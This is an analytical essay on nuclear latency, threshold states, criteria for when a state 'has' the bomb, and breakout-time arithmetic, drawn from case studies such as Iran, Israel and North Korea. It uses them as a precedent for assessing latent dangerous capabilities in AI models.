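# Nuclear latency and threshold states as a precedent for judging latent dangerous capabilities in AI models

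## What it means for a state to be near a nuclear weapon

Nuclear latency is a state's capacity to build nuclear weapons. Many states have some, often because they run civilian nuclear programs, and a few could probably build a device within months of deciding to. Officials and scholars call these few threshold states, and have argued for decades over how to tell when a state has become one. Such a state has no bomb yet, so the evidence is a mixture of equipment, stockpiles and guesses about what its leaders want. This debate is relevant to the newer problem of judging whether an AI model has a dangerous ability it has never shown.

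Iran in early 2025 is the clearest recent case. Gabbard (2025), the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee on March 25 that US intelligence agencies held that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). In the same paragraph of her statement, she described Iran's stock of enriched uranium as larger than ever and unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Iran "in essence, a threshold nuclear weapon state" (Washington Examiner, *Rubio calls Iran a ‘threshold nuclear weapon state’*).

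The two officials' statements were compatible. Gabbard described what Iran was doing and what its leader had decided, and Rubio described what Iran could do if that leader decided otherwise. But the word Rubio chose is loose enough to cover very different situations. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) quotes both Rubio and Ernest Moniz, who as US energy secretary called Iran a threshold state in August 2015, weeks after it agreed to limit its enrichment. By 2025, when Rubio used the label, Iran had accumulated uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

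In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It is still unclear how near Iran is to a weapon. As of November 2026 Iran had not let international inspectors back into the bombed sites or told them what became of its highly enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but inspectors have not yet seen.

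### Materials, treaty and inspectors

The core of a nuclear weapon is made of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, fissile materials that a state has to produce in specialized plants.

Natural uranium contains less than one percent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and some planned small reactors will need up to 20 percent. Uranium above 20 percent has few peaceful uses, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Most of the effort goes into the early stages, so uranium at 60 percent has already had most of the work needed to reach 90. Rubio said it was nine tenths of the way there. Iran's stock at that level had grown from 182 to 275 kilograms by early 2025, according to Fox News' *Marco Rubio*, a report on the same interview, and no other state without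 nuclear weapons was enriching to that level. Plutonium instead forms in reactor fuel during use, and a state extracts it from the spent fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing.

Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses, and the law reflects this. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Alvin Chew, an analyst in Singapore, points out in RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) that this right extends to enrichment for civilian purposes.

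The treaty does not define "manufacture", and a member can withdraw with ninety days' notice. According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators knowingly left these gaps because many governments would renounce the bomb only if they kept some way to build one in an emergency. A state can therefore reach the threshold without breaking the treaty, and Iranian officials have long claimed that this is all their program did. IAEA inspectors check whether a state's declarations about nuclear material and related activities are correct and complete, but no international body has a formal mandate to assess work on warheads or missiles.

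### Five attributes and a scale

In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the country's nuclear program to a car. He told an interviewer that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, though each served its own purpose. Levite and Dalton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, divide threshold status into five attributes.

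The first attribute is fissile material. The second is weaponization, which means turning that material into a working explosive device and requires trained people and facilities as well as knowledge. The third is delivery vehicles, because a usable weapon must be able to reach its target. The fourth, called militarization, covers the command and control, doctrine, training and security that let armed forces hold and use the weapon. The fifth is policy and strategy. A threshold state needs a plan for moving quickly if ordered to and for holding back until then, and some idea of what it wants to gain from its position in the meantime.

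A state can develop these attributes at different rates. A state with a large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium and little warhead work could be months from a crude device but much further from a warhead that a missile can carry. Another state might have good missiles and advanced warhead work but no fissile material, and could field a deliverable weapon soon after obtaining it. An estimate of how close a state is therefore needs to specify the endpoint, such as a crude device or a deliverable weapon.

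In practice, most assessments rest on the first attribute alone. Fissile material is hard to make, its production is relatively visible, and analysts can measure it in kilograms and compare the total with the IAEA's "significant quantity", a planning figure for the amount needed for one device. The usual measure is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon. Levite and Dalton find this focus understandable but warn that it can be badly misleading. They also hold that all five attributes are observable in theory. That is easy to accept for plants, missiles and military units, but harder for the fifth attribute, because a strategy may exist only in a few leaders' heads. They stress that leaders have reasons to deceive outsiders, and sometimes their own officials, about their intentions.

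They then place threshold status on a scale from general technical competence to weapons ready for use. The times are their own rough estimates.

| Stage | What the state has | Distance from a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | General technical capacity with no weapons orientation | More than two years |
| Nuclear hedging | A deliberate option that it can still reverse | More than six months |
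| Nuclear threshold | A program covering fissile material, basic weaponization and options for delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components of a first crude device, and an improvised means of delivery | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready for delivery | Material cores and explosive packages, kept apart from each other and from delivery vehicles | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Complete warheads on delivery vehicles | Ready |

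The timing of the upper stages is a little inconsistent. Analysts often say that a state with finished but unassembled parts is a screwdriver's turn away from a bomb. Levite and Dalton place such a state weeks away in their chart, but hours or days away in their text. They define the threshold itself more firmly, as the point at which a state would need about three to six months to have a first explosive device once its leaders gave the order. That is longer than the time given in most news reports about Iran. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026), by October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, but turning it into a device would have taken additional time.

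A larger difficulty with the scale is that it combines capability and intent on a single ladder, which works only if the two rise together. In Japan they have not. Japan has had many of the necessary technical capabilities, especially reprocessing, since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. They also see little public evidence that it has active plans for a weapons option. No row of the table describes this combination, because Japan's short timeline puts it at or near the threshold while its intent puts it under latency, a stage to which the scale assigns more than two years.

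Taiwan wanted a threshold capability well before it had the means to achieve one. Its officials said so explicitly in the 1970s and 1980s, while the program was still at an early stage.

### What "latency", "hedging" and "threshold" mean

Specialists define these terms differently. Levite and Dalton use "latency" for capabilities that a state accumulates unintentionally, through peaceful nuclear work or other military programs, with no plan to create a weapons option. Hedging begins when a government develops the capabilities on purpose but chooses not to go further for the time being. The threshold is the most advanced form of hedging. In their usage, a state reaches it through a strategy and not by accident, and one requirement is an intention to get there, even if nobody has fully spelled it out.

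Brewer, a former US intelligence and White House official writing in the Texas National Security Review, uses "latency" to describe a country's capability, regardless of its intent. Latency is a spectrum of technologies and skills. A country near the bottom might have a uranium mine and a research reactor that runs on low-enriched fuel, while one near the top might have large-scale enrichment or reprocessing, expertise in the relevant explosives, and suitable missiles. Only hedging involves intent, and Brewer describes it as "latency with intent", a phrase from the scholars Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran. Brewer says that "threshold" has no agreed definition and uses it as shorthand for Iran's high latency and its ability to turn that into a weapon quickly.

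Other usages fit neither scheme. RSIS holds that a country becomes latent all at once, when it has the expertise and infrastructure for enrichment. By that standard, Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are all latent, but a country with a reactor and no enrichment plant is not. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026), a study of Iran's changing nuclear doctrine, describes a move "from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity" in its subtitle, which implies that the latency was deliberate. South Korean politicians who call for "nuclear latency" explicitly mean a capability to develop nuclear weapons, which Levite and Dalton would call hedging.

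The choice of definition determines what counts as evidence. Suppose two analysts agree about every centrifuge and every kilogram of uranium in a country but disagree about its leaders' aims. On Brewer's usage, they agree about its latency and disagree about whether it is hedging. On Levite and Dalton's, they may disagree about its status altogether. In Iran Watch's *Secretary of State Marco Rubio With Margaret Brennan*, Rubio and Brennan, of CBS, disagreed about what counts as evidence in this way. Rubio treated physical facts as proof of Iran's purpose, citing uranium at 60 percent, facilities buried deep in a mountain, and a space program that could yield long-range missiles. Brennan replied that this was a question of intent and asked for separate evidence of it, saying US intelligence had judged that Iran wanted to be a threshold state and to use the leverage.

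There is a good case for including intention in the definition. Governments treat Japan and Iran differently, and a vocabulary that cannot distinguish them leaves out what policymakers most want to know. But if the definition includes intention, nobody can establish a state's status by inspecting it. Levite and Dalton compare a state on its way to a bomb to a mountaineer. On the lower slopes, which stand for latency, casual hikers mix with people bound for the summit. The comparison is fair, but it shows a problem with their own terms, because an observer who cannot tell the two groups apart also cannot tell latency from early hedging.

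From here on, nuclear latency means capacity alone, as it does for Brewer. Nuclear hedging means deliberately keeping or building the option to make nuclear weapons without making them. A threshold state is one that could build a nuclear device within months of deciding to, whatever its leaders intend. This definition puts Japan uncomfortably close to the Iran of early 2025. But the methods for measuring capacity and inferring intention have different track records, and a term that mixed the two would make it hard to tell which method had failed in a given case.

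### The parallel question for AI

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to cause, or help someone cause, a specified severe harm, such as a crippling attack on a power grid. A model may fail at or refuse such a task today and still do it after a modest amount of extra work, which might be better prompting, software tools or further training. Researchers call this work elicitation when its purpose is to bring out what a model can do. A dangerous capability is latent, in roughly the same sense as a state's capacity to build a bomb, if ordinary use does not show it but further work could bring it out. In both cases an assessor has to judge what work remains, who could do it and how long it would take. The comparison is weakest on intention. A state's leaders decide whether to finish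 a weapon, whereas the person who draws a dangerous capability out of a model may be its developer, a customer or a thief, and examining the model will not reveal what that person wants.

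## Where to draw the line: a test, a bomb's worth of material, or unassembled parts

How far a state is from the bomb depends on what counts as having it. The oldest criterion is that the state has exploded a nuclear device. Another is that it holds enough fissile material for one weapon. A third, which falls between these, is that it has a complete set of unassembled parts. The three criteria can give dates decades apart for the same country, and for Israel and Japan they give different answers on whether the country has crossed the line at all. Assessors of AI models similarly have to choose between waiting until a model demonstrates a dangerous capability and acting once the ingredients seem to be in place.

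### The first test

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Under Article IX, a country qualifies only if it "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. India set off a device in 1974 and more in 1998, too late to qualify. Article IX therefore determines which countries hold a legal privilege, not which ones have the bomb. Other members may not build a device even if they never explode it, because Article II separately bars them from manufacturing one. A member that secretly built an arsenal and never tested it would be breaking the treaty but would still be classed as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

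Outside the treaty, too, governments and scholars long treated the first test as the moment a country went nuclear. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, explains why this seemed natural in the 1960s. The first five nuclear powers had all tested a device before putting weapons into service. Strategists also held that a weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy believes in it, so a state that had built a bomb would want to demonstrate it. Even the United States fits the pattern, because although the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima had never been tested, it had tested a different type in New Mexico three weeks earlier. Hymans argues that without that test neither the scientists nor the politicians would have believed they had a weapon to use.

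Mian, in *A step toward what?*, reads the same history differently and thinks testing may not be a useful marker for a first, crude weapon. In June 1945, more than a month before the New Mexico test, scientists on the project proposed demonstrating the untested bomb to international observers, and they expressed no concern in their report that it might fail. Mian also cites a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which concluded in 2002 that a country could have reasonable confidence in simple nuclear weapons without testing them. Hydrogen bombs are different, since the United States needed many tests to develop them. Hymans accepts the technical point about simple weapons but doubts that many governments would rely on a weapon they had never seen work.

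### A bomb's worth of material

If a state can have a bomb without testing it, a government that waits for a test may act too late. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, made this argument with Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter in a 1979 essay. Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprinted it in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of the Wohlstetters' writings.

The essay argues that if a government could use a nuclear weapon within days or hours of deciding to, "in effect it has them", because nobody else would have time to respond. In a short war, for example, if the losing side had plutonium ready and had spent years developing the rest of the device, the winning side would have to treat it as a nuclear power. The same would be true in peacetime, because a government that could quickly assemble a weapon could make much the same threats as one that already had it. The essay also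 cites the United States in 1947, which plainly had nuclear weapons even though it kept its plutonium weapons in pieces and each took many hours to assemble.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues saw another problem with a rule that permits everything short of assembly. A state could come within a day of having a weapon without breaking any promise, so a supplier that cut off nuclear trade with it would itself be in breach. A similar problem arose after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which India described as peaceful. Canada stopped almost all nuclear cooperation with India. The United States continued, and in 1976 the State Department argued that halting uranium shipments would violate the American agreement with India.

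Arguments like these moved the line back to one significant quantity of fissile material. According to Hymans, officials never formally decided on the change but drifted toward it over about two decades while dealing with particular crises. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, routinely described states with this much material as "virtual" nuclear weapon states. When asked in 2004 whether North Korea had turned its plutonium into weapons or only into weapons-grade material, he replied, "What's the difference?" Henry Sokolski and other analysts wanted to go further and read the treaty as a ban on acquiring a significant quantity, or even the plants that could quickly produce one.

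The 1979 essay gives this criterion less support than Hymans's account suggests. The government in its example has the plutonium and has also done most of the other work. A state with only plutonium might be months or years from a weapon, in which case it would not follow that it "in effect" has one. The authors wanted to keep separated plutonium from states without weapons because outsiders could not count on seeing the remaining steps in time. That is a good reason to restrict the material, but a much weaker reason to say that whoever holds it has the bomb.

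### The last wire

A criterion based on finished parts is closer to what Wohlstetter had in mind. Levite and Dalton report that as early as 1968 US intelligence thought Israel could have nuclear weapons very quickly by connecting the "last wires". Intelligence leaked in 1970 described Israel as having enough plutonium for a weapon and components ready for quick assembly. Levite and Dalton think a state that has made the cores and the other components has arguably passed the threshold, even if it has not assembled or tested a weapon. They put India and Pakistan in this position during the 1990s, with only final assembly left.

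The people who apply this criterion often have an interest in where the line is drawn. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, was negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter aircraft to Israel with its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. US officials saw the sale as their last good chance to get Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel had already pledged not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the region, but *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006) describes the two men as coming to the talks with completely different mindsets. In a July 1969 memo that Ynetnews quotes, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Israelis thought their pledge allowed them to possess nuclear weapons as long as they did not test, deploy or publicize them.

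Kissinger then looked for a line that the United States could accept. Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes* recounts that he suggested the administration privately tolerate Israeli activity "short of assembly of a completed nuclear device". But in Kissinger (1969), *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, he also conceded that Israel might already have nuclear weapons. He concluded that Washington might only be able to persuade Israel to keep them secret, because the international consequences would begin only when the program became public. Within the same year, then, Kissinger was prepared to draw the line at assembly and, failing that, at publicity, although an outsider could not have learned much about what Israel could do from either line.

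### Hymans's case for keeping the test

Hymans treats the dispute as a measurement problem and borrows a procedure from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The procedure has three levels: the concept a researcher wants to measure, the indicator used to measure it, and the scoring of cases with that indicator.

He sees a sharp divide between states that have nuclear weapons and states that don't. He argues that getting even a small arsenal is a revolutionary act in international politics, and scholars study why states "go nuclear" in a way that they do not study why states acquire aircraft carriers. His argument relies heavily on this divide, because someone who thinks of nuclear capability as a matter of degree, as many writers on latency do, has less reason to look for a single dramatic event that marks it.

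Given this concept, a test is a natural indicator. It is sudden and usually public, and an explosion of several kilotons is hard to misrepresent. The treaty also uses it, and Hymans thinks that redefining the category would confuse states about their rights and duties. He admits that a test is only a proxy for an arsenal. After its 1998 tests, India still needed at least a year's work before it could credibly claim a force usable in an emergency. A test therefore usually comes a little before the arsenal, which he considers tolerable because it gives other governments time to adjust. But yields below about six kilotons have tended to raise doubts about whether a device worked properly. India's 1974 device may have produced only two to four kilotons, and Indian scientists thought they needed another test before weapons could enter service.

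Hymans counts ten states that had tested a device or fielded untested weapons by 2010. Most tested first, and only Israel definitely committed itself to a sizable arsenal without a test. Testing would remain a credible indicator with one exception in ten, but not with a growing class of them. Avner Cohen and Benjamin Frankel argued in 1991 that such a class existed. They called Israel's approach "opaque proliferation", meaning a state builds a working arsenal without testing or acknowledging it, and they thought Pakistan and South Africa had done the same. Cohen later changed his emphasis and described Israel as one of a kind.

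Hymans has four objections to drawing the line at a bomb's worth of material instead of a test. First, he doubts that many states want to copy Israel's policy of opacity. It has made Israel's signals to enemies unclear, stunted its internal debate on nuclear doctrine and embarrassed its diplomats. People once expected India, Pakistan and North Korea to follow Israel, but all three eventually tested.

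He also objects that outsiders often cannot tell whether a state has a significant quantity. They can detect a test, but they have to estimate a secret stock of plutonium, and a government that wants a frightening estimate can usually find one within the range of uncertainty. This objection is strong, but the same uncertainty can also lead analysts to miss material that exists.

The next objection is that a state may have the material and still fail to make a weapon. The remaining work is technically hard, and bad management or domestic politics can delay it for years.

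His last objection is about incentives. If other governments treat a significant quantity as equivalent to a bomb, weak states may see an easy way into the nuclear club, and Japan might accept a status it never chose. Supporters of the material criterion expect the opposite, that states will avoid making material if doing so brands them as nuclear powers. Hymans presents both accounts as plausible. Without evidence for either, this objection is the weakest of the four.

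After defending the test as the dividing line, he concedes that nobody really knows why it has worked so well. The old explanation was that states follow deterrence theory, but the superpowers' behavior in the Cold War makes that hard to believe. He therefore proposes asking what makes states test or hold back, and his tentative answer is that it depends on who runs the program. Putting untested weapons into service makes most sense for a state that wants to surprise its enemies, and armed forces are more drawn to offensive plans than civilian agencies are. He therefore expects civilian-run programs to test first almost always, though military-run programs may sometimes skip testing.

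The ten cases fit this only loosely. All the civilian-run programs tested first, but so did at least three of the six military-run ones. The result is suggestive at best, because there are so few cases and Hymans formed the hypothesis knowing how they had turned out. He still counts a state that has not tested as non-nuclear, and uses the hypothesis only to add an asterisk if the state's military runs the program and it has a significant quantity.

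The absence of a nuclear test is informative only if the state had a reason to test. Similarly, the fact that an AI model has never shown a dangerous capability means little unless somebody was able to elicit it and had a reason to do so openly.

### The North Korean evidence

Hymans argues against the material criterion mainly with the case of North Korea. In 1983 the CIA saw no basis for believing that the country had the facilities or materials for nuclear weapons. By November 1993 a US National Intelligence Estimate, which pools the judgments of the intelligence agencies, had put the chance that North Korea had one or two weapons at "better than even", though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress, without giving odds, that the United States had assessed since the early 1990s that North Korea had one weapon and possibly two.

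North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, the weakest first test of any country. Hymans concluded that North Korea was still a non-nuclear state "in spite of itself". In May 2008, during negotiations, it handed over about 18,000 pages of technical records. According to press reports, they showed that it had removed no plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor before 1992. If so, in the early 1990s it lacked even the material assumed in the estimate. The North Korean government had its own reasons for wanting people to believe the records, though Hymans thought they would be very hard to fabricate.

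American analysts made two separate mistakes. They overestimated how much plutonium North Korea had, and they assumed that plutonium would soon become a weapon. The 2008 records bear on the first mistake, and the failed 2006 test bears on the second. That test also complicates the use of testing as the criterion. North Korea did explode a device, so a simple yes-or-no scoring would count it as a nuclear power. Hymans avoids this by requiring the test to succeed, but deciding whether it did requires some of the expert judgment that a test was supposed to make unnecessary.

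Later events weakened part of Hymans's case. He had called the reports of North Korean uranium enrichment "quite suspect", but in November 2010, months after his article appeared, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. It tested nuclear devices again in 2013, twice in 2016 and once in 2017, and most estimates put the last explosion above 100 kilotons. Levite and Dalton now list the country among the states that succeeded in getting the bomb. These events don't show that the 1993 estimate was right when analysts made it, but a government that had relied on Hymans's skepticism in 2010 would have underestimated how far the program would go.

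### How the criteria fare on other cases

Historically, states have tended to test late or not at all, and to have enough material for a bomb early. Drawing the line at a full set of unassembled parts gives the most sensible dates, but outsiders have seldom been able to see the parts. The table gives rough dates from published accounts, and several are disputed.

| State | First test | Material for one bomb | Complete set of parts | Usable weapons |
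|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | None known | By about 1968 | About 1968 | Between 1967 and 1973 |
| India | 1974, then 1998 | By 1974 | 1980s or early 1990s | Early 1990s to 1999 |
| South Africa | 1979, if at all | By 1979 | By 1979 | 1979 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | About 1990 | Early 1990s | 1990 to 1999 |
| Japan | None | Long ago | None known | None |

The test criterion fails most clearly for Israel, which it would still classify as non-nuclear after half a century with an arsenal. Hymans replies that nobody was fooled, because US intelligence learned of the weapons very shortly after Israel had them. Whether this is true depends on when Israel got them. *Israel crosses the threshold* records that in January 1968 the State Department's official view was that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon". If Israel already had usable weapons in 1967, the earliest date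 Hymans allows, part of the US government was badly behind.

Japan is the opposite case. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) reports that Japan has separated thousands of significant quantities of plutonium from spent fuel, yet it has no nuclear weapons. The paper adds that Japan's political institutions contain many obstacles to a quick decision to build one. Anyone who draws the line at material alone has to call Japan a nuclear power or make an exception for it.

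For India, the test criterion gives a date that is either too early or too late. India set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974, but Levite and Dalton think it did not begin producing weapon components until sometime in the 1980s or early 1990s, so 1974 is too early by a decade or more. The openly military tests of 1998 are too late, because for several years before them India could probably have assembled a bomb in hours or days. The material criterion would put the date no later than 1974, since India must have had enough plutonium by then to make the device it exploded.

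Preventing a nuclear test may not stop a country from building weapons, as South Africa shows. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium, and both pressed it to stop. South Africa did not use the site, but it built six weapons between 1979 and 1989, all of which it later dismantled. Brazil also dug shafts for nuclear tests, but it never used them and never acquired a weapon. In these two cases, test preparations were not a reliable sign of whether a country would go on to build a weapon.

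Mian treats South Africa's six weapons as untested, but Hymans and Gratias think there is considerable circumstantial evidence of a secret test in September 1979, so they take South Africa off the list of exceptions. They may be right, but this does little to support using a test as a public marker, since specialists still disagree decades later about whether this one happened. A similar dispute is less likely now, because the international sensor network set up to monitor a ban on nuclear testing was sensitive enough to detect North Korea's feeble explosion in 2006.

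The date Pakistan became a nuclear-armed state depends on what "having" a weapon means. In 2010 Hymans thought Pakistan had probably fielded weapons before testing them. Three years later he and Gratias concluded that it had not. They cite Pervez Musharraf, the former president, who said that Pakistan had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. They also cite Samar Mubarakmand, a leading Pakistani physicist, who recalled that the country needed the tests to validate its design. Levite and Dalton, however, report that Pakistan purportedly began manufacturing weapons in the early 1990s and stored the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles separately.

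These accounts may all be true. A Pakistani general in 1995 might reasonably have doubted that the weapon would work, while an Indian general planned for the possibility that it would. Hymans and Gratias give priority to the owner's confidence, which is a sensible way to judge whether a government would rely on its weapon, but an opponent has to take seriously even a device that only might work.

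### Two red lines for Iran

In 2012, the choice of criterion bore on whether to go to war with Iran. President Obama said that the United States would not accept Iran having a nuclear weapon. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, wanted to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapons *capability*, and drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations that September. Israeli officials said the line stood for 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. With that much, Iran would have needed about one to two months to make a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium if everything went to plan. Iran would therefore have crossed Netanyahu's line before it met even the material criterion.

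Hymans and Gratias argue that the two leaders' underlying disagreement was about whether Iran would test. If Iran was likely to test before it fielded a weapon, other governments could wait, because preparations for a full-scale test would be visible. If it was likely to build an untested arsenal in secret, they could hope to track its stock of material but none of the later steps. Hymans and Gratias think a test was much more likely, and they give two kinds of evidence.

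One is a comparison with Israel, which draws on Cohen's work and lists four conditions that made Israeli opacity possible. The memory of the Holocaust made the bomb a painful subject at home, and strong state institutions were able to keep the secret. The United States accepted the opacity after Nixon and Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, reached an understanding in 1969. No neighbor had nuclear weapons that Israel needed to deter. French help and very capable scientists gave Israel confidence in an untested design.

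Hymans and Gratias argue that Iran in 2013 met none of these conditions. Its politicians discussed the bomb fairly openly and its factions fought over the nuclear program. The United States was an adversary and would expose whatever it found. Israel and Pakistan already had nuclear weapons, and Iran's technical record was mediocre. Opacity would not help with sanctions either, because a state cannot persuade others to lift sanctions while it refuses to say whether it has weapons. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that Iran would copy Israel, but, as Hymans and Gratias acknowledge, it cannot rule out that Iran might choose opacity for reasons of its own.

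Hymans and Gratias also use an original data set of 35 Iranian flight tests of medium-range missiles and space rockets, from July 1998 to July 2012. Eleven took place before 2006 and 24 after that. At least four of the first seven launches failed. Iran confirmed 29 of the 35, sometimes after a delay. Hymans and Gratias attribute 16 of the tests mainly to technical or operational needs, 12 to a wish to send a signal abroad, and seven to domestic politics. Sanctions and threats of attack did not slow the program. Israel's first known ballistic missile launch from its own territory, by contrast, came in 1987, nearly twenty years after it had deployed such missiles, and Israel did not openly announce a launch until 2008.

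This is better evidence than the usual speculation about what Iran might find advantageous, and it suggests that Iranian leaders liked to see a weapon work and to show others that they had it. It is less clear whether they would have treated a bomb the same way. The list includes only tests that became public, so it would not reveal a system that Iran had fielded without a public test. The idea that missile tests predict nuclear tests also rests on very few countries, mainly India, Pakistan and Israel. A first nuclear test would have been a far bigger step than another missile launch, because it would have ended any doubt about what Iran was doing.

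Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, raised the most serious practical difficulty with waiting. If Iran went to the threshold and stopped, he did not know how anyone could verify that it had not assembled a weapon. Hymans and Gratias answer that Gates also expected test preparations to be easy to see, but that helps only if Iran tests. Obama's stated line was about having a weapon, and an untested bomb in a tunnel would have crossed it. The safety of a line drawn at a test therefore depends on a forecast about Iranian motives. If the forecast were wrong, other governments might find out only after Iran had its weapon.

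The cautious alternative also has a problem, because it can lead analysts to treat a lack of information as evidence. Around the end of 1999, the CIA told President Clinton that it could no longer rule out that Iran already had nuclear weapons. The agency had no new intelligence, but had reconsidered the fact that it could not prove Iran had not bought fissile material in the former Soviet Union. By that standard, a state can hardly ever show that it has not crossed the line.

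Iran had not conducted a nuclear test when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, or when they went to war with it in 2026. Stopping short of a test therefore gave Iran no protection. This does not refute Hymans and Gratias, who were asking when Iran should count as a nuclear power and said explicitly that they were not settling what to do about it. Their forecast also remains untested, because Iran never reached the point of fielding a weapon, with or without a test. Levite and Dalton think that some governments, including Iran's, may now conclude that they need nuclear weapons rather than just a threshold capability, while others may decide that even approaching the threshold is too dangerous.

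## How breakout time is calculated

To judge how close a state is to a bomb before it tests one, governments usually watch its fissile material and express the distance as a breakout time. The calculation needs four inputs: the amount of material a weapon requires, the stock the state already has, the work needed to enrich that stock to weapons grade, and the rate at which the state's centrifuges can do it. Dividing the work by the rate gives the time. Analysts broadly agree on this method but choose different values for nearly every input, and their estimates for the same country at the same date have differed by a factor of two.

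Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, distinguishes a legal sense of "breakout", in which a state breaks its promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from a technical one, in which it gets a weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. The breakout time that officials quote is narrower than either, because it usually covers only the time needed to produce the nuclear material. For Iran that material is enriched uranium, since the country has no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

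### How much material a weapon needs

Breakout time is usually measured against the significant quantity, which the IAEA sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the agency defines it as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses during processing, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. Because the 25 kilograms refer only to uranium-235, a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 percent weighs about 27.8 kilograms.

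Some experts think the figure is much too high. Cochran and Paine (1995) argued this in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, summarize the argument that, in Iran's case, moderately skilled builders could make a bomb with as little as 7 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium if they accepted a yield slightly below that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Department of Energy also uses a lower figure for plutonium, 4 kilograms instead of 8. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, attributes the difference to the department's assumptions about the adversary.

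Kelsey Davenport gives the main reply in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020). She points out that states with small warheads have built and tested weapons before, whereas Iran has not and would probably need a full significant quantity or more to cover wastage. That is a reasonable guess about a beginner's first bomb. But the IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. Cochran and Paine have the better argument on that definition, because a state could plausibly have a moderately skilled team.

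Moore attributes the unchanged number mainly to the cost of inspections rather than to facts about weapons. Inspectors have to visit a plant often enough that the state cannot divert a significant quantity between visits. Halving the figure for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money, so member states treat any change as political. The 25 and 8 kilogram figures therefore partly reflect how much inspection governments will pay for.

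### Separative work

Enrichment splits a batch of uranium, the feed, into a smaller portion richer in uranium-235, the product, and a depleted remainder, the tails. Let F, P and T be the weights of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and f, p and t the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears along the way, which gives two equations for the mass balance:

F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

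SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, and leaves tails of 0.3 percent. By mass balance, the feed is F = (p − t) / (f − t), or about 218 kilograms. About 217 kilograms of that end up as tails. The value function is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the separative work is about 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU.

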